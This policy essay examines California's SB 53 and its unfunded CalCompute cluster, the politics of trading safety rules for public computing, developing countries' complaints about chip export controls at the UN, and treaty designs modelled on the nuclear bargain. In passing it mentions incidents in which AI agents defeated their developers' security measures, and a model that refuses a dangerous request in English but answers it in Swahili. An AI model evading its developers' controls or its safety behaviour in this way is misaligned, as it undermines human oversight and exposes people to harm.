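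The change in liability matters more than the smaller fines. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue a developer for failing to take reasonable care. Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty only if it fails to publish or report required information, makes a false statement about its risks or violates its own framework. A developer that met these requirements would owe the state nothing even if one of its models contributed to a disaster, although victims could still sue under other laws.

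### New supporters and softer opponents

Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, supported SB 53. In a letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Anthropic said that it and other leading developers already followed most of these practices, and that a law would stop companies from dropping them to compete. The letter does not mention CalCompute.

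The University of California, which stood to host the cluster, also registered its support. Researchers from seven of its campuses had opposed SB 1047, but the university and its professors are separate parties, so its support is weak evidence of a reversal, and some of those researchers may not have changed their minds. Li's role in the working group is even weaker evidence, since the group took no position on any legislation.

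The California Chamber of Commerce moved from opposing SB 1047 to opposing SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. Together with two technology trade groups, it acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but complained about a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error. The three groups also said the revenue threshold would miss small companies with dangerous models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, opposed both bills.

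Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, as they had SB 1047, joined this time by the Secure AI Project, a safety group. Unions also supported the bill, including the California Federation of Labor Unions and the state's Service Employees International Union.

### No money for the consortium

On the day Newsom signed the bill, supporters described CalCompute as if it already existed. The Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) announced that the law "creates CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster". Teri Olle, director of its California branch, said the state now had "an investment in the computing power" for public-minded innovation. Two weeks later, Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) more accurately described an initiative to look into building a cluster.

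The statute calls for a 14-member consortium to write a framework covering CalCompute's cost, governance and users by January 1, 2027. The consortium would then dissolve. The statute's CalCompute section takes effect only when a budget or another law funds it, and SB 53 provided no money.

The state's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) estimated that the consortium's work would cost only $2.5 million. According to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026), CalCompute was dropped from the budget during a review in May 2026. *General Fund Discretionary Spending in the 2026‑27 Spending Plan* (2026), from the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, lists about $5.7 billion of discretionary spending, and none of the items under GovOps or the University of California is for CalCompute. The university's items include $5.3 million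 for lights at the Berkeley stadium, about twice the estimate for the consortium's work. California could evidently fund projects of this size, so lawmakers must have cared less about this one.

The official consortium does not exist. The GovOps secretary was supposed to choose eight members, the Speaker of the Assembly three from labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee three from public-interest groups. All 14 seats are empty because no money has been appropriated, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, a non-profit that campaigns for the cluster.

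The coalition decided to write the report itself, with GovOps's approval. It now calls itself the 2026 CalCompute Consortium and includes researchers from seven California universities, StateScoop reports. In an online funding appeal posted under the name CalCompute, the group tells donors that it is not a government agency and asks for $3,700 for AI writing and research tools and $10,000 for computing. The $13,700 total is about 0.5% of GovOps's cost estimate for the report. At $2 an hour per GPU, $10,000 would rent 50 H100s for about four days.

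The state's register of required documents, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, lists the framework as due on January 1, 2027, and shows no filing. The coalition may well meet that deadline, and a map of who in California has computing and who lacks it would be useful. But the legislature's advice would come from people who already want the cluster, whereas the statute had called for a panel with seats reserved for unions and consumer advocates.

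### What the universities are building

California's public colleges already share a computing network, CENIC AIR, that does not depend on SB 53. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC), which runs it with the network operator CENIC, reported that the network had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses in March 2026 (SDSC 2026). Each college buys and houses its own machines, while SDSC and CENIC handle the specialist work of running them.

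The network has almost 11 times as many GPUs as Empire AI's first machine in New York. Its chips are spread across the state, so it cannot replace a large cluster. Even if all of them were H100s working as one system at 40% utilisation, they would take about seven and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The network suits teaching and smaller research projects, which is what many academics need.

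More proposals are coming from individual university systems. The community colleges have asked the state for $21 million for their own AI network, more than eight times the cost of the CalCompute study, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). The colleges say the network would cost a fraction of what commercial products do. The University of California is considering something similar, and California State University has begun talking to both systems about working together.

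All three systems continue to buy from AI companies. In November 2026 the University of California announced another agreement to give students ChatGPT. Newsom had negotiated half-price access to Claude for state agencies that June. These contracts let people use AI but don't give researchers the hardware to train a model or the weights to inspect one.

### When a promise can buy support

Legislators often trade votes, a practice called logrolling. A legislator who wants a bridge, for example, may vote for a colleague's farm subsidy in return for the colleague's vote on the bridge. Both gain because each barely minds the other's measure. Interest groups can make the same kind of trade with endorsements, testimony and lobbying.

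A group that would otherwise oppose a restriction has reason to accept computing in exchange when:

p × V > C

V is what the computing is worth to the group, p is the chance that it will arrive, and C is what the restriction would cost the group. Suppose a start-up values time on a public cluster at $100,000 and expects a new safety rule to cost it $20,000. It should accept the package if it thinks the cluster has more than a 20% chance of opening in time. With no budget or opening date for the cluster, the start-up might reasonably put the chance at 5%, which makes the promise worth $5,000. The sponsor gains only if the group can change votes or quiet an opponent.

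SB 53 placed almost no burden on nearly everyone outside the biggest companies, so they could easily accept its doubtful promise of a public computing cluster. But they might have accepted the bill just as readily without that promise. A concession is most useful when a rule is burdensome, and then its recipients need good reason to expect that it will be delivered. SB 1047 was a burdensome bill, and its offer of a cluster was no more certain than the one in SB 53.

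The timing also put the access camp at a disadvantage. The disclosure rules took effect without waiting for CalCompute, so supporters of the rules no longer needed anything from the people who wanted the cluster. New York avoided this problem by funding Empire AI before legislators introduced the RAISE Act. California could also have avoided it by delaying the rules until CalCompute was funded, but safety groups would have had good reason to refuse, because one bad budget year could then have blocked the rules.

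### Who had something to trade

Academics should be the natural recipients of this concession, since most of them have little computing power. The University of California's support is also politically valuable because it is a large employer with influence throughout the state. But the university had less reason to expect a benefit, because the floor analysis warned that it might have to bear significant costs to run the cluster, with private donations covering only part. It may have endorsed the bill because it wanted CalCompute, or only because a mild law no longer worried it. Meanwhile, many of its researchers could use CENIC AIR without waiting for the state to build CalCompute.

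Start-ups are a harder case because they need computing soon. A company with 18 months of money left gets little from a cluster whose designers had until 2027 to report. Several small AI companies supported the bill, but small companies had also supported SB 1047, so this is weak evidence that the offer won anyone over. The Chamber of Progress claimed to speak for start-ups when it warned that safety protocols would divert their resources. Some of its complaints concerned a $100 million computing threshold that was no longer in the bill, and the final text exempts any start-up below 10²⁶ operations.

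The law offers unions three seats on the consortium and asks for a plan that gives priority to public employees, which the state could have provided at little expense. Unions have influence with California's Democratic majority, and they could value a say in the consortium even if the state never acquired any chips. But the seats depended on the same $2.5 million, so labour has not received them either. The unions' reasons for supporting the bill are not on the public record, and its whistleblower protections would be reason enough for many of them.

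Economic Security California Action comes closest to being a group that supported safety rules because of public computing. It had promoted CalCompute since 2024 and sponsored both bills. But it also wanted to hold large companies accountable, so it had reasons to support the rules for their own sake. Its national affiliate was still calling for binding AI safety standards in September 2026, after the budget had left CalCompute out. If the movement had supported the rules in exchange for the cluster, its support would probably have weakened when the state did not fund it.

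CalCompute mattered little to open-source developers. They wanted the freedom to publish models, and they got it when Wiener left the duty of care and the ban on risky releases out of SB 53. Their support is politically valuable because many researchers and small companies rely on open models and object loudly to laws that threaten them. Wiener's two bills suggest that a sponsor who needs the developers' consent would do better to change the rules they oppose than to offer computing time.

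### Safety groups and AI companies on public computing

There is good evidence that some safety researchers sincerely supported public computing. Heim and Anderljung backed the national research cloud in 2022, before they had anything to gain from a political trade, since Congress was not considering a licensing law. They also asked for safety reviews that made the programme harder to run.

The Secure AI Project's support is harder to interpret. In a letter for SB 53, written with groups that campaign for fairer access to technology, the project called CalCompute "groundbreaking" and predicted that it would "democratize AI research in California". But this passage comes near the end, after a long argument for transparency. A sponsor has good reason to praise every part of its bill, particularly in a letter it signs with partners who care about a different part, so the praise could be tactical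 as well as sincere.

In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and others told Senate leaders the minimum they would accept in a federal AI law. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asks for mandatory government standards, independent evaluations and respect for state laws. It does not ask for public computing, even though Economic Security Project Action also signed. This suggests that none of the groups would hold up a safety law to get a public computing cluster. It does not mean they oppose one, since the letter concerned frontier risks and also left out whistleblower protections.

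The CREATE AI Act, which would give the federal research cloud a permanent basis in law, is a clearer test of companies' support for public computing than California's bills because it regulates no developer. OpenAI endorsed the act in July 2024 and also contributed to the NAIRR pilot. It opposed SB 1047 a few weeks after the endorsement, so including CalCompute in that bill did not persuade it to accept the safety rules. OpenAI's motives for supporting public computing may have been mixed, because researchers who use donated services can become customers, but whatever its motives, a company that already favours a benefit has no reason to accept regulation in exchange for it.

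In 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to delete a rule on cloud prices that would have helped smaller buyers. It supported SB 53 after legislators had met its main objections to the earlier bill, so its support can be explained without CalCompute.

### What each side risks

A safety advocate could object that a public cluster speeds up the technology it is meant to offset. More people would work on training methods, and a discovery that halves the cost of a capability would help frontier companies as well as universities. If California built a cluster large enough to train a model like DeepSeek-R1, the state might pay for models that its law does not cover.

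The size of that risk depends on who gets the computing time. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 called for a way to judge the future harm of each CalCompute project. SB 53 calls only for a process to choose users and projects, which could include a safety review but does not have to. The coalition writing the report plans to consider whether people could abuse the cluster and what safeguards it needs. Restricting the machines to safety research would reduce the danger, but it would also make them much less useful to a biologist or a start-up, and therefore a weaker concession.

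Access advocates risk giving their support for nothing. SB 1047 and SB 53 both offered them a study but no money. When advocates call the result a public cluster, they make it easier for politicians to take credit without paying for it. They also make it harder for safety groups to win support with another such promise, because anyone who remembers 2025 will discount it.

Still, some advocates may have been sensible to support the bill. A section of law with no budget gives them a name, a deadline and a design to campaign for, and an appropriation is easier to win than a whole new programme. If they gave up nothing by supporting it, even a small chance of a cluster made their support worthwhile. Supporting it looks less sensible for groups that could have used their influence on other demands.

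### Why SB 53 passed and SB 1047 did not

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, but CalCompute is a poor explanation for the different outcomes, because both bills contained it in nearly the same form and neither funded it.

Wiener cut back the safety duties considerably, dropping the ban on risky releases, the duty of care and the checks on cloud customers. In the last weeks of the 2025 session, legislators removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change who the law covered, leaving the Department of Technology to advise the legislature on changes. These amendments answered complaints from industry. Anthropic cited the bill's reliance on disclosure as a reason for its support, and the trade groups acknowledged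 that the changes had improved the bill.

Newsom's working group probably also mattered. It gave him a report to point to when he signed a frontier law a year after rejecting one, and it made opposition awkward for academics who respected its leaders. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the bill's milder duties, because the group recommended transparency and Wiener largely confined the bill to that. But the group did not propose many of the concessions legislators made in September. For example, legislators removed the audits even though the group had favoured independent evaluation. This suggests that industry pressure had a separate effect.

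CalCompute could still have helped the bill slightly. It kept Economic Security California Action in the coalition as a sponsor and let Wiener present the bill as good for innovation. It may also have made the first Senate vote easier, although the whistleblower protections were popular too. The size of this effect is unknown because no legislator has had to choose between versions of SB 53 with and without CalCompute.

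### A surcharge that would tie the two together

California is now considering much stricter rules. In September 2026 Newsom signed *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), which sets up a system to certify independent organisations that check AI models for safety. The same month, his *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) called for further proposals after incidents in which AI agents had defeated their developers' security measures.

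GovOps published its answer in November. It recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, mandatory outside testing and state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement does not list CalCompute among the recommendations, but the report calls for a publicly owned cluster on which independent researchers could test advanced models. A surcharge on the fees developers pay to the verification organisations would fund it, StateScoop reports.

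The surcharge would link the restriction on developers to public access to computing for the first time in California. More mandatory testing would bring in more money for the cluster, so universities that used the cluster would have a reason to defend the testing rules. Safety groups would also have a use for the machines. But the surcharge may not raise enough to buy the chips. At the roughly $25,000 per H100 that Harithas's estimate implies, 5,000 chips would cost $125 million, and a 10% surcharge would raise that much only if developers paid $1.25 billion in fees. The surcharge could pay for the design study much sooner, once developers had paid $25 million in fees.

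The two camps also want different things from the cluster. Daniel Romo, who directs the volunteer consortium, welcomed the proposal but told StateScoop that safety oversight was "such a small aspect" of what communities needed. He wants universities, non-profits and community groups to share the computing and to have a say in how the state uses AI. If developers' testing fees pay for the machines, safety testing will have the strongest claim on them, and the access camp may get less computing time than it expects.

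Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on safety legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Shutdown powers and mandatory tests would burden developers far more than SB 53 does, so supporters will need more allies than they did in 2025. The people still waiting for CalCompute could therefore ask for the $2.5 million in exchange for endorsing the next bill.

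## Developing countries' objections at the United Nations, 2023 to 2026

Developing countries have taken their complaints about AI to the United Nations, where every country has one vote, because governments in Africa and Latin America have little influence over American export controls. Many of these complaints amount to a charge of technology denial, meaning that states with a technology use controls to keep others from developing it.

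### Reactors, rockets and supercomputers

The charge comes from older disputes over nuclear power and missiles. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. In 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporting countries then met in London to agree what they would refuse to sell, and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1987 seven rich countries set up a similar arrangement for missile technology. Many developing countries objected that a club of sellers was adding conditions the buyers had never negotiated.

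India had a particular grievance over a 1991 deal in which its space agency agreed to buy Soviet engines for launching satellites, along with the technology to make them. The United States imposed sanctions over the deal in 1992, and Russia then sold India finished engines but withheld the technology. India did not successfully fly a rocket with its own version of the engine until 2014. In the 1980s the United States had also refused to sell India the powerful Cray supercomputer it wanted, and India founded a government centre to build its own machines.

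The suppliers had reason to be cautious, since a reactor can produce plutonium for a bomb and India later built nuclear weapons. AI chips raise the same difficulty, because either a weather service or an army can use a cluster of H100s, and the exporter cannot tell from the hardware which it will be.

Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Every country has an equal right to develop and use AI for peaceful purposes.
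2. Building advanced AI takes chips that only a few countries can supply.
3. Export controls keep some countries from buying the chips they need for peaceful work.
4. A supplier may interfere with that right only through rules that are fair to the countries they bind.
5. The chip controls are unfair, because they discriminate, the countries they bind had no say in them, and they preserve the suppliers' lead.

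Therefore the suppliers should lift the controls or negotiate fair ones.

Some governments go further and ask rich countries to provide chips, money or training. This demand needs a further justification, because a duty not to block a purchase does not imply a duty to pay for it. Diplomats often fail to separate the two demands, which helps explain how a UN resolution can promise substantial assistance without affecting any export controls.

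The claim that the controls are unfair combines three complaints with different remedies. One is discrimination, which occurs when a buyer's nationality determines what it may have. Biden's Diffusion Rule discriminated openly by setting a quota for India but not for Japan. Applying the same limit to every country would remove this complaint.

Suppliers also write controls without involving the countries that must follow them. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a September 2024 report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven non-UN international AI initiatives it examined. A seat in the negotiations would help those countries even if the resulting limits were just as strict.

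The complaint that controls freeze an existing lead is the hardest to satisfy. If every country negotiated and accepted the same cap of 10²⁶ FLOP for training a model, companies that had already passed it would keep their models, clusters and engineers, while a country that had trained nothing could never catch up. To answer the technology-denial argument, supporters of a global cap would therefore have to offer something that narrows the gap, in addition to treating every country alike.

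### How the wording softened

President Xi Jinping announced China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* on October 18, 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip export controls. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, linked the two events and quoted China's Commerce Ministry condemning American "unilateral bullying".

China's initiative contains most of the developing countries' argument. China wanted all countries to have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It wanted safety as well as access, and called for risk-based testing and AI that always remains under human control. But ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* points out that the initiative also protects China's own access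 to AI. China is the main target of the chip controls and has the world's second-largest stock of compute, which makes it an awkward spokesman for countries that have almost none.

The United States led the first General Assembly resolution on AI. More than 120 other countries backed it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on March 21, 2024, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. In the resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), members agreed to help developing countries get financing and "harness data and compute resources". They called for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", a standard UN phrase that lets the technology's owner refuse.

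China led another resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted on July 1 with over 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. In it, members asked for "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". A Chinese diplomat could read that phrase as a criticism of chip controls, while an American could read it as a description of ordinary trade. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, made a sharper complaint about a proposed American rule to restrict investment in Chinese AI.

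In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued their own statement on AI. They asserted every country's right to develop AI and asked for access to "critical components", which must include chips. They did not revive the language about coercive measures. India and the United Arab Emirates, another member, were trying to buy large numbers of American chips, so they had a reason for restraint.

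| Text | Access | Capacity | Unilateral measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's initiative, October 2023 | "equal rights to develop and use AI" | Assistance to developing countries | Opposes "unilateral coercive measures" |
| US-led resolution, March 2024 | "inclusive and equitable access to the benefits" | Financing, and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" | No mention |
| China-led resolution, July 2024 | "equal opportunities" in designing and using AI | Training, joint laboratories, and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" | Concern about "actions inconsistent with international law" |
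| BRICS statement, July 2025 | A right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI" | Finance, skills and "critical components" | No direct mention; wants to "avoid barriers" to supply chains |

China could publish its initiative alone, but the resolutions needed the consent of countries that impose or support the chip controls. The United States does not accept that its controls break international law, so winning its support required wording that it could apply to other countries. Both resolutions and the BRICS statement also exclude military AI. American officials justify the controls mainly by citing military risk, so they can endorse all of this language and keep every control in place.

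None of these texts limits how much compute anyone may use for training. The BRICS leaders did ask for a prudent approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. They worried that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" would deepen inequality and dependence. People who want a compute cap mostly fear that nobody will be able to control such a system. A cap enforced by the current leaders in AI might make loss of control less likely but concentrate power further.

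### The proposed fund for AI capacity

To address the gap in computing, the UN advisory body proposed a network that would give researchers around the world computing resources and datasets, and a fund that would invest in compute and models, according to Capacity Media's *UN experts propose global AI framework to foster equitable development*. The body said the fund would put "a floor under the AI divide". The aim was to give each region a minimum capacity to adapt and build models for local needs, far short of parity with the United States.

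Governments weakened the idea within days. In the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted by consensus that month, they asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the proposal into account, but did not create the fund. They looked mainly to companies and philanthropists for the money (United Nations' *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*). Alison Gillwald, a South African digital policy researcher, told TechCentral that negotiators had also removed a solidarity fund for infrastructure from the compact.

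UN Secretary-General António Guterres reported back in July 2025. His report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". Countries in the lowest tier have unstable electricity, weak internet connections, few experts and hardly any organised data. Guterres suggested that these countries and those in the tier above combine a small amount of local computing with rented cloud services, which would cost less at the start. Aid, philanthropy or domestic revenue would have to pay for it, because expected returns are too low to attract enough private investors.

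A year later the fund still didn't exist. In July 2026 the South Centre, a policy organisation that developing countries run together, asked governments to establish it (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). By September the proposal was for $3 billion, according to *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026). The capacity network was somewhat further along, with centres nominated in more than 20 countries.

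Three billion dollars would be a lot for most of the recipients and very little for the industry. At $25,000 per H100, and ignoring buildings, power and staff, the whole sum would buy:

3,000,000,000 ÷ 25,000 = 120,000 chips

That is about 0.7% of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Shared equally, it would give roughly 1,000 chips to each of the 118 countries that the advisory body found outside the main AI initiatives. At 40% utilisation, a cluster that size would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and nearly eight years to reach 10²⁶. A fund like this could give many countries their first serious research machine without worrying those who want to limit computing power at the frontier, but it would do almost nothing to address the complaint that controls preserve an existing lead.

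### New Delhi, Geneva and Shanghai

Governments had a chance to make concrete commitments at three large meetings in 2026. The first, India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, was also the first major AI summit held in the Global South, a common name for developing countries.

India told the leaders' plenary that it had 38,000 GPUs in service and would add 24,000, according to Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 1*. The government subsidises time on these chips for Indian start-ups and researchers, who pay around 65 rupees an hour, or less than a dollar. The programme has more chips than South Korea's public computing programme and far more than the NAIRR pilot. If every chip had been an H100, the total of 62,000 would have exceeded the quota of about 50,000 in Biden's abandoned Diffusion Rule, so India had a real reason to oppose that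 rule.

Among other governments at the plenary, Kazakhstan announced an AI hub with a one-gigawatt data centre, and Slovakia presented a new supercomputer. Several ministers from smaller countries warned that AI was concentrating power and wealth in a few nations and companies, according to Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 2* (2026). India's subsidised chips will help researchers in countries such as Malawi only if India lets foreigners use them.

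The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. It was the first AI forum open to all 193 member states under a General Assembly mandate, and nearly 170 of them took part. More than 1,500 people and organisations sent written submissions before the meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This ranking suggests that many governments would be less interested in a treaty offering only safety than in one that also offered help with building capacity, though it does not show that they dismissed safety.

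Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN. In the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), it predicted that the next divide would be over "access to the capacity to shape technology". The group asked for financing, technology transfer, stronger universities and regulators, and help with computing, data and energy. The statement did not mention export controls. The members may have thought other obstacles mattered more, or they may have been unable to agree, since the bloc includes countries under US restrictions and countries hoping to buy from the US.

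The Dialogue itself committed no chips and no money. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on September 8. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office, they saw four areas of emerging convergence:

- AI could do a great deal for development if countries build "capacity, not access alone".
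- Gaps in infrastructure, connectivity, computing power, data and skills still shape who can develop and govern AI, so investment and access to technology are essential.
- Governments and companies must protect human rights, and children in particular.
- No single government or company can govern AI alone.

The co-chairs had no power to bind anyone, and none of the four points concerns export controls or limits on frontier training. The next session is in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects its co-chairs to work towards common understandings on priority areas. It also notes that a universal forum has difficulty agreeing on anything specific because it includes everyone.

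Less than two weeks after the Geneva meeting, China hosted its annual AI conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation a year earlier. Schoemaker describes it as a body for cooperation that does not make rules. China's planning agency also released an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security, but Tanner and colleagues mention no specific amount of money or number of chips for either the organisation or the plan.

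China has less hardware to give away than the United States, partly because of the export controls. It can more easily offer open-weight models, which cost nothing to copy. For a government that mainly wants working AI, these models may be worth more than a place in a UN discussion, but sharing them won't produce any limit on frontier AI.

### How much the controls matter to poor countries

Supporters of the controls reply that their target is a military rival, not poor countries. This was largely true of the October 2022 controls on China. A year later, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found GPUs for rent in only one African country. Washington had not yet proposed any quotas, so quotas could not explain this.

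The reply has since become weaker. In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirements to more than 40 further countries, including Laos and Yemen, to stop resale to China. The Diffusion Rule would have added most of the world. In November 2026 Washington added licence requirements for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, none of them a military rival of the United States. The fear of smuggling behind these requirements is reasonable, but a Brazilian firm that has done nothing wrong still has to wait for a licence. The affected countries also have no say in the controls, even when the target is justified.

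A different reply is that poor countries would suffer from dangerous AI too. An engineered disease would spread across borders, and a country with few security experts is an easier target for automated hacking. Developing countries' own institutions accept much of this. In a July 2024 commentary for the South Centre, *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, Munoz Tellez complained that the American-led resolution did not sufficiently recognise the risks.

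But shared danger is a reason for limits that apply to everyone, whereas chip controls restrict buyers abroad and let American companies train models of any size at home. If a model built in California could cause a disaster in Kenya, Kenya has an interest in limiting the Californian company, and restricting Kenyan chip purchases does nothing to help. The argument from shared danger supports a cap on the computing power used to train the most advanced models much better than it supports the export rules that governments have adopted.

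Wider access to compute could also help with safety. In Geneva, one speaker argued that the countries with the most computing power also decide which risks researchers measure and which languages they test, according to a UN transcript. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, and China has another 15%. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Swahili, and a research group in Nairobi would be well placed to notice this if it had the machines to run the tests. Testing takes far less compute than training, so a $3 billion fund could pay for a lot of it.

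The most persuasive reply is that electricity, skills and money limit access more than any export control does. Guterres's report supports this for the poorest countries. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, compared with 59% of all UN members. About 2.2 billion people are still offline. The 1,000 chips that each country might get from the fund would draw perhaps 1.4 megawatts with their servers and cooling, which isn't much, but they would need it without interruption. One buyer could have imported 1,700 chips each year under the Diffusion Rule without using up any quota, so abolishing every export control would change almost nothing for a country like this.

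Kazakhstan is in a different position. A gigawatt could run roughly 700,000 H100s, 14 times a country's quota under the Diffusion Rule. A government that has found the power and the investors still needs permission to buy chips, an obstacle it cannot remove by itself. The controls therefore matter most to developing countries that are starting to catch up, which is consistent with the complaint that they freeze the existing lead. Poorer countries may reasonably object as well, since they hope to reach that stage, but for now they would gain more from new power lines than from licences to buy chips.

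### Chips, services and distrust of both suppliers

These differences divide the Global South. India and Kazakhstan want large data centres on their own soil, and their need for American chips to run them affects their diplomacy. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips and minerals, along with nine other new partners, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. El Salvador's ambassador was co-chairing the UN's universal forum less than two weeks after the country joined this much more selective group. The State Department is offering a modest $1 million to $50 million for each of three projects connected with Pax Silica, starting with a system to speed up shipments through Panama's ports.

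Many other governments want AI services that work and that they can afford, such as a model that a health ministry can use in a local language and pay for in local currency. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes an African "AI factory" initiative that aims at both, and a Brazilian plan that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. The paper recommends that countries pool their computing in coalitions like these, because the UN cannot impose limits on the United States or China. Common testing methods would also help developers in small countries, who could show once that a product is safe instead of paying for separate certification in every market.

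Access to services is the easiest of these demands to combine with limits on frontier AI. A cap on the largest training runs does not affect someone who uses a translation tool, unless it delays a better version. The drawback is dependence on foreign companies, which Schoemaker calls "dependency with better access". American chatbots received about 93% of visits to the main AI chatbot sites in August 2025 and Chinese ones about 6%, according to a RAND analysis that Third World Network cites. A company in either country can raise its prices or withdraw, and its government can order it to.

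Some civil-society groups reject both the United States and China as suppliers. Before the Geneva meeting, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance published *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They wrote that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while people in the South supply cheap labour, minerals, land and water. On this view, the technology-denial argument is too narrow, because a country could win the right to buy unlimited chips and still end up with a foreign company's data centre, a strained water supply and no more control than before.

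These groups disagree with their own governments about more than chips. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that the Group of 77's speech in Geneva did not mention human rights, although Uruguay, which delivered the speech, did mention them in its national statement. The two networks made human rights central. They also want AI development to respect environmental limits, which would be hard to reconcile with a race to build gigawatt data centres.

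The networks want governments to invest in "global public compute" and to apply a principle from climate agreements, common but differentiated responsibilities, under which every country has duties but rich ones have more. For AI, that could mean strict limits and larger payments for the countries with the biggest clusters, and looser limits for everyone else. Compared with a uniform cap, this would more directly address the complaint that limits freeze the current leaders' advantage. It would also require the United States and China to accept tighter rules than their competitors, and neither has offered to.

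## Treaty designs that trade limits for access, 2023 to 2026

Calls for an international agency to police AI spread in mid-2023. The model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supporters included the Pope and UN Secretary-General António Guterres, but few explained why a country without frontier AI should join. Four later proposals offer such countries some form of access to AI if they accept limits on it. Three of the four draw on the treaty or the IAEA.

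### The nuclear bargain

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the IAEA inspect their reactors. In return, Article IV promises them "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses, and Article VI commits the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament.

Suppliers kept the promise fairly well for ordinary reactors. South Korea imported its first reactors, learned to build its own and later sold four to the United Arab Emirates. The IAEA also helps poorer members with radiotherapy, crop breeding and water management. Voluntary contributions of roughly €90 million a year, about the price of 4,000 H100 chips, fund much of this work.

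Suppliers shared far less of the technology that could readily be used to make a bomb. They have long restricted sales of enrichment plants, which can make both reactor fuel and material for weapons, and the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States. Article V of the treaty promised the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for uses such as digging canals, but no nuclear power ever carried one out for another country under the treaty.

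Membership has not guaranteed better treatment either. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group let its members sell to India, which had not signed the treaty. The nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads. Countries that refrained from building a bomb can reasonably say they kept their side of the bargain better than the nuclear powers did.

AI chips differ from nuclear material in ways that make the nuclear bargain harder to copy. In most reactor fuel, up to 5% of the uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, compared with about 90% in weapons. Inspectors can measure that difference, but they have no comparable test for chips. Countries can also benefit from nuclear electricity without wanting weapons, whereas a more capable general-purpose model is often both the benefit they want and the danger a treaty would limit.

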